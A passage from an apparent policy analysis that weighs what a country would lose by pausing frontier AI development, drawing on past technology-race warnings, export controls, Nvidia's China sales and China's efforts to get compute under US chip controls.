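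The SST is an exception because Britain and France built Concorde. If every country had cancelled its supersonic airliner in 1971, people might still be arguing about the $17.1 billion. Cases in which a rival carried on are the most useful for judging a unilateral pause because they show roughly what the restrained country missed. But they are not a random sample, since people choose which ones to cite already knowing how they turned out. Advocates of restraint tend to cite Concorde, and its opponents tend to cite GM crops.

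Another bias in these cases is that governments find it easier to stop technologies that already look weak, so past cancellations probably understate what it would cost to stop frontier AI. By March 1971 the American government had paid 79% of the SST's costs, because manufacturers and airlines would not bear the risk. Britain cut AI research that had few commercial customers. By contrast, private companies are spending their own money on frontier AI and already have more than a billion users.

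Restraint can also affect whether a technology succeeds at all. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over its land, which denied Concorde some of its best routes. Officials had intended to impose a ban even while planning an American supersonic airliner, but after that project was cancelled, no American manufacturer had a reason to argue for looser rules. Europe's rejection of GM food likewise reduced the return on developing GM crops everywhere. When the country holding back is also one of the largest customers, its rivals may win a smaller market than forecasts assume. The United States could have this effect on Chinese AI only if it limited the use of foreign models as well as the training of its own.

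## Did losing a technology race make countries poorer?

The forecast that Concorde would cost the United States billions of dollars in trade was one of many warnings about losing a technology race. Between the 1950s and the 2010s, Americans also heard that they were falling behind in missiles, intelligent computers, television, memory chips and 5G mobile networks. They did lose the market for memory chips, so that case is the best test of the economic cost of coming second.

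### Was there a missile gap?

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by 1962, or possibly by 1961 (CIA 1959). The columnist Joseph Alsop wrote in 1959 that it might have 1,500 by 1963, when the United States would have 130 (Military Wiki).

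The official forecast soon fell. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*. In September 1961, with much better information, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. Even that was probably too high. A later estimate published by the State Department found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers.

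Some of the people who gave the warning had something to gain from it. Air Force intelligence favoured the high end of the range, and the Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. A CIA history (1975) describes the Air Force's dispute with the rest of the intelligence community over the size and pace of the Soviet programme. John F. Kennedy attacked the government over the gap in his campaigns for the Senate and the presidency. But the civilian analysts were wrong too. In its 1968 *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, the CIA admitted that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects.

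The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed missile gap compared the missiles the United States planned to build with those the Soviet Union was expected to have. The early forecasts relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. Predictions that China will pool its chips for a race to superintelligence risk a similar error, because they also start from what a rival could do.

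### What became of Japan's computers and televisions?

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason and converse. A year later the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take the lead in computing and, as a result, in the world economy. They wanted a national centre to compete with Japan. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold AI software.

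The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. American computer and chip companies set up a joint research centre in Texas, and Britain started the Alvey programme. Japan spent about $400 million on its project and built working machines, but they needed unusual software that few customers wanted, and ordinary computers got faster every year. When Japan's project ended in 1992, the government offered its software free to anyone. Strategic Computing missed its most ambitious goals too. The American computer industry grew quickly in the 1990s anyway, mostly because of personal computers, packaged software and the internet.

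Japan also had an early lead in high-definition television, which its public broadcaster had been developing since the 1960s. In 1988 the American Electronics Association, a trade group, warned that if American companies won only a small part of this market, their share of world sales of chips and personal computers could fall by about half by 2010. It reasoned that the new televisions would need so many advanced chips that the companies making the sets would come to lead in chipmaking too. The association then asked for $1.35 billion in federal aid, but its members never got most of it. In 1989 the Congressional Budget Office doubted that television would matter so much to the chip industry.

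American companies made hardly any high-definition sets, and Zenith, the last big American television maker, sold control to South Korea's LG in 1995. Yet American companies still had nearly half of the world chip market in 2010. Their share of personal computer sales fell a long way, but that was because Asian manufacturers had become better and cheaper at making computers. Japan gained little from being first, because its system was analogue. In 1990 the American company General Instrument proposed a fully digital system, which made the Japanese one obsolete before many people had bought it.

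### What did America lose with memory chips?

American companies sold nearly all the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in the early 1970s. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies sold around 80% of it. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost and petitioned the government for help in 1985. The chipmakers and some Pentagon advisers called memory a "technology driver". They argued that factories learned to make other chips by making memory in huge volumes, so a country that lost its memory industry would later lose other chips, then computers and advanced weapons.

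American chipmakers got the protection they wanted. In 1986, Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open its own market to foreign chips. The US government also paid about $100 million a year towards Sematech, a consortium that researched manufacturing methods.

The United States lost the memory market, as predicted. Intel, which had started as a memory company, gave up DRAM in 1985, lost $173 million in 1986 and cut more than a quarter of its jobs. Japan overtook the United States in total chip sales that year. But the further losses that had been predicted did not follow. Intel concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that run computers, and by 1993 the United States led in total sales again. Irwin and Klenow found that practice with one generation of memory chips hardly carried over to the next. This suggests why the "technology driver" argument failed, since practice with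 memory was even less likely to decide who made the best processors.

Government help may have contributed to the recovery, though economists disagree about how much. The 1986 agreement also raised memory prices, which hurt American computer makers. South Korean companies overtook their Japanese rivals in DRAM in the late 1990s, and Japan's last big DRAM maker, Elpida, went bankrupt in 2012 and became part of the American company Micron. The United States still buys much of the memory for its AI data centres from South Korea, so some of the profits from the AI boom go to Korean shareholders.

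### What was winning 5G supposed to bring?

In 2017 the consultancy Accenture estimated that 5G could bring the United States $275 billion of investment, up to 3 million jobs and $500 billion of extra GDP, or about 2.5% of GDP at the time. It did the work for CTIA, the lobby group for American wireless companies, which wanted cities to make it cheaper and quicker to put up antennas. President Trump repeated the figures in April 2019 and said that America had to win the race.

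But Accenture had estimated the benefit of building 5G networks, not the benefit of building them before China did. If a country gets the same network a year later, it loses a year of the benefit and keeps the rest. The jobs forecast is hard to check because there are no official statistics on jobs due to 5G. But employment at American wireless carriers has fallen since 2017, and the carriers have struggled to charge more for the faster service. China had built more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024, far more than any other country, but its economic growth slowed over the same period.

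CTIA also credited America's lead in 4G, the previous generation, with the success of American app companies. But the first commercial 4G networks opened in Stockholm and Oslo in December 2009, a year before Verizon's, and American companies still built most of the leading apps.

| | Who gave the warning | Did the rival get ahead? | Did the predicted harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile gap** | The Air Force, politicians and intelligence analysts | No | No |
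| **Fifth-generation computers** | An AI researcher who had founded AI companies | No | No |
| **High-definition television** | Electronics companies seeking federal aid | Yes, but with a system that soon became obsolete | Not in chips, and in computers for other reasons |
| **Memory chips** | Chipmakers seeking protection | Yes | Only in memory |
| **5G** | Wireless companies seeking easier rules | Yes, in the size of its network | No sign of it so far |

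The warnings in the last three rows were more accurate about the rival than about the consequences. Responses to the warnings, such as Sematech, may have prevented some of the harm. But Congress refused most of the help the television lobby wanted, and the American chip industry prospered anyway.

All five warnings concerned the United States, which has many other industries to fall back on. Finland's economy was less diverse. In 2000, the phone maker Nokia accounted for about 4% of Finnish GDP and a fifth of the country's exports. Apple and Google then took over the smartphone market, and in 2015 Finnish income per person was still lower than in 2008. Losing the smartphone race helped make Finland poorer, along with the financial crisis and a declining paper industry.

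### Do countries grow by inventing or by adopting?

Many warnings about losing a technology race rest on the leading-sectors theory. According to a book review published by the IMF (2024), historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised the idea that a country rises by being first with a disruptive technology. In this theory, the country dominates the new industry, earns exceptional profits while rivals catch up, and turns its wealth into power.

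*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. The gains arrive decades after the invention and are scattered across the whole economy. Ding thinks that who invented the technology matters less than how many people can put it to work. He therefore looks at "skill infrastructure", the schools, universities and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and keep them in touch with industry.

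Ding's first case is Britain's industrial revolution. The leading-sectors account centres on cotton, which Britain came to dominate, but Ding emphasises iron machinery, which spread through many trades. France had the better scientific schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. By 1850 Britain had about 700 mechanics' institutes, which taught technical subjects to working people. The gains also came slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam power added little to British growth before 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's first engines came into use.

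Before 1914, Germany and the United States were challenging Britain. Germany made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes and led in much of chemistry. The United States was behind in science but ahead in using machine tools to make identical parts, which let factories build sewing machines, bicycles and cars without fitting each piece by hand. New colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts.

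The economist Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, in 1990 dollars, show how the three countries fared:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1913 income as a share of Britain's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | $3,190 | $4,921 | 100% |
| **United States** | $2,445 | $5,301 | 108% |
| **Germany** | $1,839 | $3,648 | 74% |

As Ding's theory predicts, the United States overtook Britain after spreading machine tools most widely, while Germany did not overtake it despite dominating dyes. But Germany was also catching up quickly, from a start of 58% of British income, and its strength in chemicals may have helped. The United States also had abundant land and minerals and a huge home market.

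Ding's third case is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips by the late 1980s. Many people expected its economy to overtake America's, but computers spread faster in the United States, where universities trained many more programmers. In 1995 Americans had nearly three times as many personal computers per person as the Japanese. The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated that Japan's total factor productivity grew 2.4% a year from 1983 to 1991 but only 0.2% for the rest of the 1990s. A property crash and weak banks also held Japan back, so slow adoption of computers can explain only part of the slump.

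Ding studied only three cases and chose the decisive technology in each already knowing which country had won. Somebody writing in 1900 could reasonably have picked chemicals or electricity over machine tools. Still, each case counts against the belief that the country with the most exciting new industry will win.

Ding has applied the same measures to AI. Using rankings from 2020, he placed China about 14th in the world at producing innovations but about 47th at spreading them. He also counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher publishing at the leading AI conferences, compared with 29 in China. In a 2025 interview with Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?*, he again argued that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on using them widely. But his figures predate ChatGPT, and China now aims to close the gap between innovation and adoption through its AI Plus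 plan.

### Could AI cause another great divergence?

The White House's economists put more weight on leading. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) considers whether AI could widen the gap between countries as the Industrial Revolution did, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the others. It finds the United States first on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third. In 2024, private AI investment was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although Chinese public spending on AI may have reached $56 billion in 2025. The paper also promotes President Trump's AI policies, which fill its last main chapter.

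The Council's collected forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP range from 0.9% to 45%, most of them over about ten years. The Council thinks the lowest few are already too low, because AI investment alone raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But that figure measures spending, not the productivity gains that the low forecasts estimate.

Countries that industrialised after Britain did not necessarily fall further behind it. Germany industrialised decades later, yet by Maddison's estimates its income per person rose from 63% of Britain's in 1820 to 74% in 1913. Over the same period, income per person in China, which hardly industrialised, fell from 35% of Britain's to 11%. The income gap widened mainly between countries that adopted the new machines and countries that did not, often because of war or colonial rule. A country that paused AI research for a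 year but kept using AI would be much more like Germany than China.

The AI figures the Council cites fit this reading. A Microsoft report found that only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, but that the furthest behind of the seven, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months. Countries differ much more in how much they use AI. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, partly because many people there lack electricity.

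The Council mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis, but it cites economist Robin Hanson's estimate that AI able to do every human task could make the economy grow by 45% a year, which would be far outside the historical record.

### Could an early lead in AI compound?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how AGI could make history a bad guide. An economy cannot quickly produce more workers, but with AGI it could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output to spend the same way. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so a country with a small lead would keep pulling further ahead.

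Suppose two equal economies grow by 3% a year at first, their growth rates rise in proportion to their output, and one starts a year after the other. The early starter is 3% richer after one year, 30% richer after 30 years, and four times as rich after 33 years. Soon after that, the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe part of the path. If growth had stayed at 3%, the early starter would still be only 3% richer.

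Forethought considers several objections and finds one fairly convincing, which is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The leader's own companies would make copying easier by competing to sell AI abroad. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI directs workers in German factories to build advanced robots. If several AI companies competed for the work, much of the gain could go to the Germans, and the robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean giving up profitable sales.

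A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* commented on the forum LessWrong that copying would soon become much harder. Once AI did the research, no human would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. On this view, a lead of a few months could be enough.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, modelled when a lead would fade and when it would grow. The model follows the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Copying shrinks both gaps. But better AI encourages wider use, and wider use improves the AI through learning by doing. If chips are plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the gaps widen when

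β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

where β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ is how strongly better technology widens use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. If each gap would close at 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the leader pulls away.

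Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different assumptions. The follower caught up in about 20% of runs, whether the leader's head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the gaps larger. When investment responded quickly, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year one. In 96% of the runs with a gap that large, a lead in AI technology helped the leader get further ahead, as it would if AI were improving its own successors.

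These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Sytsma gave the strength of self-improvement a range from −0.3 to 0.5 and treated every value as equally likely, so in nearly two-thirds of the runs a technological lead was set to reinforce itself. He also assumed that AI can replace all human labour and stays under control. The more useful result is that whether the follower caught up depended mostly on how fast the technology spread and whether AI was improving itself. The length of the head start had little effect.

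### What if a country paused research but kept adopting AI?

If the leading-sectors theory is right, a country that paused AI development alone would give up the most profitable new industry of its time, and further losses would follow. The memory-chip case suggests that a large economy, at least, could lose such an industry permanently without the further losses.

Ding's theory predicts that the loss from a pause would be small for several years, because most firms have barely begun to use existing AI. The Council reports that only about 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. If a pause moved engineers and chips from training new models to helping firms use current ones, the country might gain for a while. This depends on the country having good models to use. Germany was able to buy or copy British machines, but a foreign government could refuse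 to sell its best AI. A long pause in the United States might also leave American firms choosing between ageing domestic models and newer Chinese ones.

If AI becomes able to improve itself, the timing of the pause matters more than its length. The pause would cost little if it ended before any country reached that stage and the pausing country was still ahead, but if it let a rival get there first, it could cost more than all the other losses combined. Even then, continuing to adopt AI would give the pausing country some protection, because using AI widely is one way to build a lasting advantage. A companion post to the RAND report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that China could gain an advantage through large-scale deployment and construction without having the best models.

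Sytsma recommends that governments watch how quickly AI use is growing, how much countries are investing in hardware, and how much experience from use is improving the models. A country could pause and plan to resume if these signs showed a rival starting to pull away. But it would have to act early. Sytsma simulated moderately strong restrictions on the leader's chips and AI development, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

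## What did sellers lose when export controls closed a market to them?

The United States lost the memory-chip market to Japanese competitors, but it has also deliberately given up foreign sales by imposing export controls on its own companies. These controls are useful evidence about a unilateral pause because competitors abroad remain free to make the sales that American companies give up.

A company under export controls can keep improving its product and selling it everywhere else. The main difference under a limit on training is that an AI developer could sell in every market, but its models would get older. It would probably lose less in a short pause than a company legally shut out of a market altogether, but it could lose more in a long one, because its products would fall behind everywhere, including at home.

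### What did Cold War controls cost?

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers, machine tools and other advanced goods to communist countries. American limits were far tighter than the allies', according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, so when the United States refused a licence, a foreign producer often made the sale instead. American companies also needed licences for many sales to friendly countries, in case the buyer passed the goods on.

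In 1987 the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* estimated that the controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion (about 0.2% of GDP) and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries made up about $5.9 billion of this, and lost sales to communist countries about $1.4 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the controls gave foreign buyers "clear incentives" to avoid American products if they could get similar ones elsewhere, and some European buyers were already doing so.

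The dollar had peaked early in 1985, so American goods were expensive for foreigners even without controls. The National Academies tried to count only the losses due to controls, but acknowledged that these were hard to isolate, and did not consider controls a leading cause of the country's recent trade decline. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who oversaw the controls, denounced the study and its authors, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, argued that superior technology was a major part of the West's military strength. His argument concerns what the country got in return for the lost sales and does not affect the estimate of their size.

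Including knock-on effects on other businesses raised the estimate to $17.1 billion. That figure probably overstates the loss because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* points out, the cost to the economy is usually a fraction of the lost sales. If the workers and capital behind the $7.3 billion of lost exports could have earned 70% as much in other work, the country would have lost about $2.2 billion of income. The Congressional Research Service put the loss in later years at between $500 million and $14 billion. Even the top of that range may be too low if companies with less revenue also innovate less.

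### Did satellite makers lose their lead?

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after launch. A congressional committee concluded that American companies had given China information useful for its missiles while helping to investigate launch failures. Congress put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, starting in March 1999. Exporters then needed the State Department's permission to sell a satellite or a part for one, and in practice could no longer send satellites to China for launch.

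The French company Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing "ITAR-free" satellites without American parts. Its customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets, as Indonesia's Indosat and Europe's Eutelsat did.

According to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, American companies earned 63% of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue in 1996–98 but an average of 42% in the years after the change. The world total was around $10 billion a year, so the 21-point drop was worth about $2 billion a year. But when the Air Force and the Commerce Department surveyed the industry in 2007, companies blamed the rules for only about $600 million a year in lost sales.

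Much of the fall in market share therefore probably had other causes. Telecoms companies ordered fewer satellites after the dotcom crash, and a strong dollar helped European manufacturers until about 2002. The survey may have missed some losses, though, because companies could not report foreign orders they were never invited to bid for.

Thales Alenia gave up its ITAR-free line in about 2013, after American officials found that an American company had supplied some of the parts. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, but kept the ban on exports to China. American companies lead again today, mainly because of SpaceX, which operates more satellites than everyone else combined. But SpaceX mostly builds small satellites for its own Starlink internet service, so its success does not mean the older manufacturers won back their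 customers.

### Did encryption controls ruin American software?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally export it only with 40-bit keys, although they sold 128-bit versions at home. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In January 1997 a graduate student in California broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

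The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of computer-company chief executives, warned in the mid-1990s that the industry could lose $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of the controls. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years.

In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The German company Brokat did well selling strong encryption to banks that needed more security than exported American browsers offered, but it became insolvent in 2001. Microsoft's annual revenue, meanwhile, rose from $5.9 billion in 1995 to $23 billion in 2000. Most of Microsoft's customers wanted an operating system or office software, and those who needed better encryption could add a foreign product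 and keep the American one.

The forecasts of lost sales were not fully tested, because the US government relaxed its encryption controls in stages and lifted most of those on commercial products in January 2000. Still, the software industry grew quickly during several years of controls. Foreign customers who added a Chinese model to their American cloud services during an AI pause would be acting much like those who added foreign encryption to American software in the 1990s.

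### Did chip controls end American leadership?

American companies had 48% of world chip sales in 2018. In March 2020, before the toughest chip controls, Boston Consulting Group's *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* predicted that their share would fall to about 40% within three to five years if existing restrictions continued. If the United States stopped all chip sales to Chinese customers, it predicted a fall to about 30% over the same period. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, commissioned the report.

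The 30% figure is easy to reproduce. World sales in 2018 were $469 billion, of which American companies made $226 billion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, drawing on BCG's work, put the revenue at stake in China at $83 billion a year and the jobs at 124,000. If foreign rivals took all $83 billion, American companies would keep $143 billion of the $469 billion, or about 30%.

BCG also expected the losses to compound. Chipmakers pay for research out of their sales, so lower sales would lead to less research, worse chips, and even lower sales. BCG thought South Korea would probably overtake the United States within a few years and that China might lead in the long run.

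The controls became much stricter from October 2022, although they were never a complete ban. Yet by the Semiconductor Industry Association's count, American companies had about half of world chip sales in both 2023 and 2024, and South Korean companies had about a fifth in 2024. High memory prices have probably raised South Korea's share since then, but that would be because of the AI boom, not because American companies lost Chinese customers.

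BCG got the market share wrong but may have been right about the effect of the controls. If the AI boom would have raised the American share to 58% without the controls, then the controls lowered it by eight percentage points, as BCG predicted for the milder case. BCG assumed that sales outside China would stay much the same, but they grew enormously. A falling share would have been just as hard to interpret, because the fall could have had other causes. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) reported that the American share of revenue from chip design had dropped from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020, mostly before the controls, and could reach 36% by 2030 if the government did nothing.

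Other forecasts also assumed broader restrictions than the government imposed. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, estimated in 2019 that overly broad controls on new technologies could cost $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) modelled a complete loss of American chip sales to China, although it acknowledged that the actual controls were limited.

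### Did new customers replace the old ones?

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happened to American suppliers when the US government restricted exports to particular Chinese companies. It used records of which companies supplied which to compare suppliers that had a restricted customer with other American suppliers, before and after the restrictions.

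The affected suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended. They also became less likely to start selling to other Chinese companies, because they feared those companies might pass the technology on, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the study that article describes, found no evidence that suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

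The affected suppliers lost $130 billion of market value in total, an average of $857 million each, which implies there were about 150 of them. They did not replace the customers they lost, and their revenue, profitability, bank borrowing and employment fell. Adding the $130 billion to the lost revenue would count some losses twice, because share prices already reflect expected losses. The $130 billion is also based on investors' expectations soon after each announcement, which may have been too pessimistic.

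*US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, concluded that the controls were depriving American companies of the revenue they needed to keep their lead. Nvidia is the best test of this claim because it had more to lose in China than almost any other chip designer.

### How much did Nvidia lose in China?

The US controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, so it designed weaker ones for Chinese customers. The government restricted those a year later, and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could not cancel. When licences came through in August, it sold only about $60 million of H20s under them. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's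 share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

Nvidia's *Segment Information* and its later quarterly filing give its revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong:

| Period | Total revenue | From China-based customers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year to January 2024** | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| **Year to January 2025** | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% |
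| **Year to January 2026** | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| **Six months to July 2026** | $177.8 billion | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Besides AI chips for Chinese data centres, these figures include products such as gaming chips, and equipment that Chinese companies buy for use in other countries. Sales of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and the more powerful H200, show the effect of the controls more clearly. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion worth of Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to April 2025 and none in the same quarter a year later.

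American rules first shut Nvidia out of China, but by 2026 Chinese rules were also keeping it out. Washington began to license small numbers of H200s in February 2026, but Beijing restricted purchases, so Nvidia could not sell all that its licences allowed. It also had to absorb a 25% American tariff on each chip. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, but the company then stopped shipping again, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no data-centre revenue from China (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

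Nvidia's total revenue still doubled, to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 from $57.0 billion a year earlier, according to Nvidia. From the year ending in January 2025 to the year ending in January 2026, its revenue from China-based customers fell by $5.4 billion, while its revenue from all other customers rose by $91 billion.

Nvidia might have grown even faster without the controls. If China-based customers had still provided 19% of revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year, and sales to everyone else had been the same, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $27 billion greater. That estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia could not make enough systems to meet demand, so it could sell other customers the chips it could not sell in China.

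Nvidia prospered while the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied struggled to find new customers, partly because almost every large technology company wanted Nvidia's product. The AI boom also happened to create new demand just as Nvidia lost China. A supplier of ordinary components with spare capacity doesn't have other buyers waiting for its products.

Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62% more than a year earlier. That was 7.5% of its revenue. At the same share, the extra $27 billion in revenue would have added only about $2 billion, or 15%, to the research budget.

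### When did lost sales become lost leadership?

Lost sales seem to be more dangerous when foreign companies can supply a good substitute, when the controls last long enough for those companies to build up their business, and when the lost revenue had been paying for research. Satellites met the first two conditions, because European manufacturers could already build good ones and the rules lasted for 15 years. But the Pentagon and other agencies kept paying American companies to develop satellites, so those companies did not depend on exports for all their research. Foreign encryption was good too, but customers could add it to American software, and the controls loosened within a few years.

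Nvidia lost its lead inside China, where Beijing wants buyers to choose domestic chips. It has kept its lead elsewhere, partly because customers there could not easily find a substitute for its best products. They might still find one if Chinese chips improve and become widely available abroad.

The threat to research depends on how much revenue a company loses, how much of that it can replace, and how much of its research it funds from sales. If a company loses 20% of its revenue, replaces half of that with new customers, and funds all its research from sales, its research budget falls by 10%. If investors or the government pay for half the research, the budget falls by 5%. In BCG's severe case, American chipmakers would lose 37% of their revenue and replace none of it, which is why BCG predicted such a steep decline.

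An AI pause would meet the first condition for many customers, because Chinese open-weight models can already do a lot of routine work, but a pause of a few months would not meet the second. A pause would also affect research differently from export controls, since a limit on training would stop some research even at a company with plenty of money. Lost revenue would matter more when the pause ended and the company had to pay to catch up.

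Nvidia's success after losing China may therefore not predict how an AI developer would fare in a long pause. Nvidia could replace Chinese customers because it kept improving its chips, but a developer that could not train better models would find it harder every month to replace lost customers.

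## What has happened to China's AI industry under chip controls?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, while American companies have bought as many as they could get. This is the closest case to one large country slowing its AI development while its rival carries on. It differs from a pause because China did not choose to slow down. The controls also limited only its compute, so Chinese laboratories could keep hiring, experimenting and training. And Beijing could help its companies get around the controls, whereas a government that chose to pause would have to enforce its own rules.

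### What do the rules cover?

In August 2022 the US government limited sales of software for designing the most advanced chips. Two months later it imposed broad restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking machines, and barred Americans from helping some Chinese chip factories, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes the strategy as denying China the chips, then the tools to make chips, then the components to make the tools.

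The US government tightened its limits on chip exports to China in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the change.

Policy has been less consistent since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips around the world, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Officials had previously refused most licences for such sales, but from January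 2026 they considered each application on its merits, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*.

The latest change closed a large gap that had let Chinese companies use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

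### How did Chinese companies get compute anyway?

Chinese companies began by buying the chips that export controls still allowed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, nearly three-fifths of them weaker models that American companies had designed for Chinese customers. The true share may be lower, because the projection included H20 chips that Nvidia may never have delivered.

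Chinese companies also stockpiled parts. Before the limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, they bought more than 10 million stacks of it from foreign suppliers, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. China's recent chip production may therefore overstate what the country can make by itself, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

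Smugglers have supplied more chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million chips. Even if they were all H100s, they would have more computing power than all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

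Renting chips abroad was legal and harder to stop. Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, trained their leading models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The November rule threatens this source. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business, and thinks Chinese labs may move training back to China and serve customers from abroad.

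### How did they manage with less?

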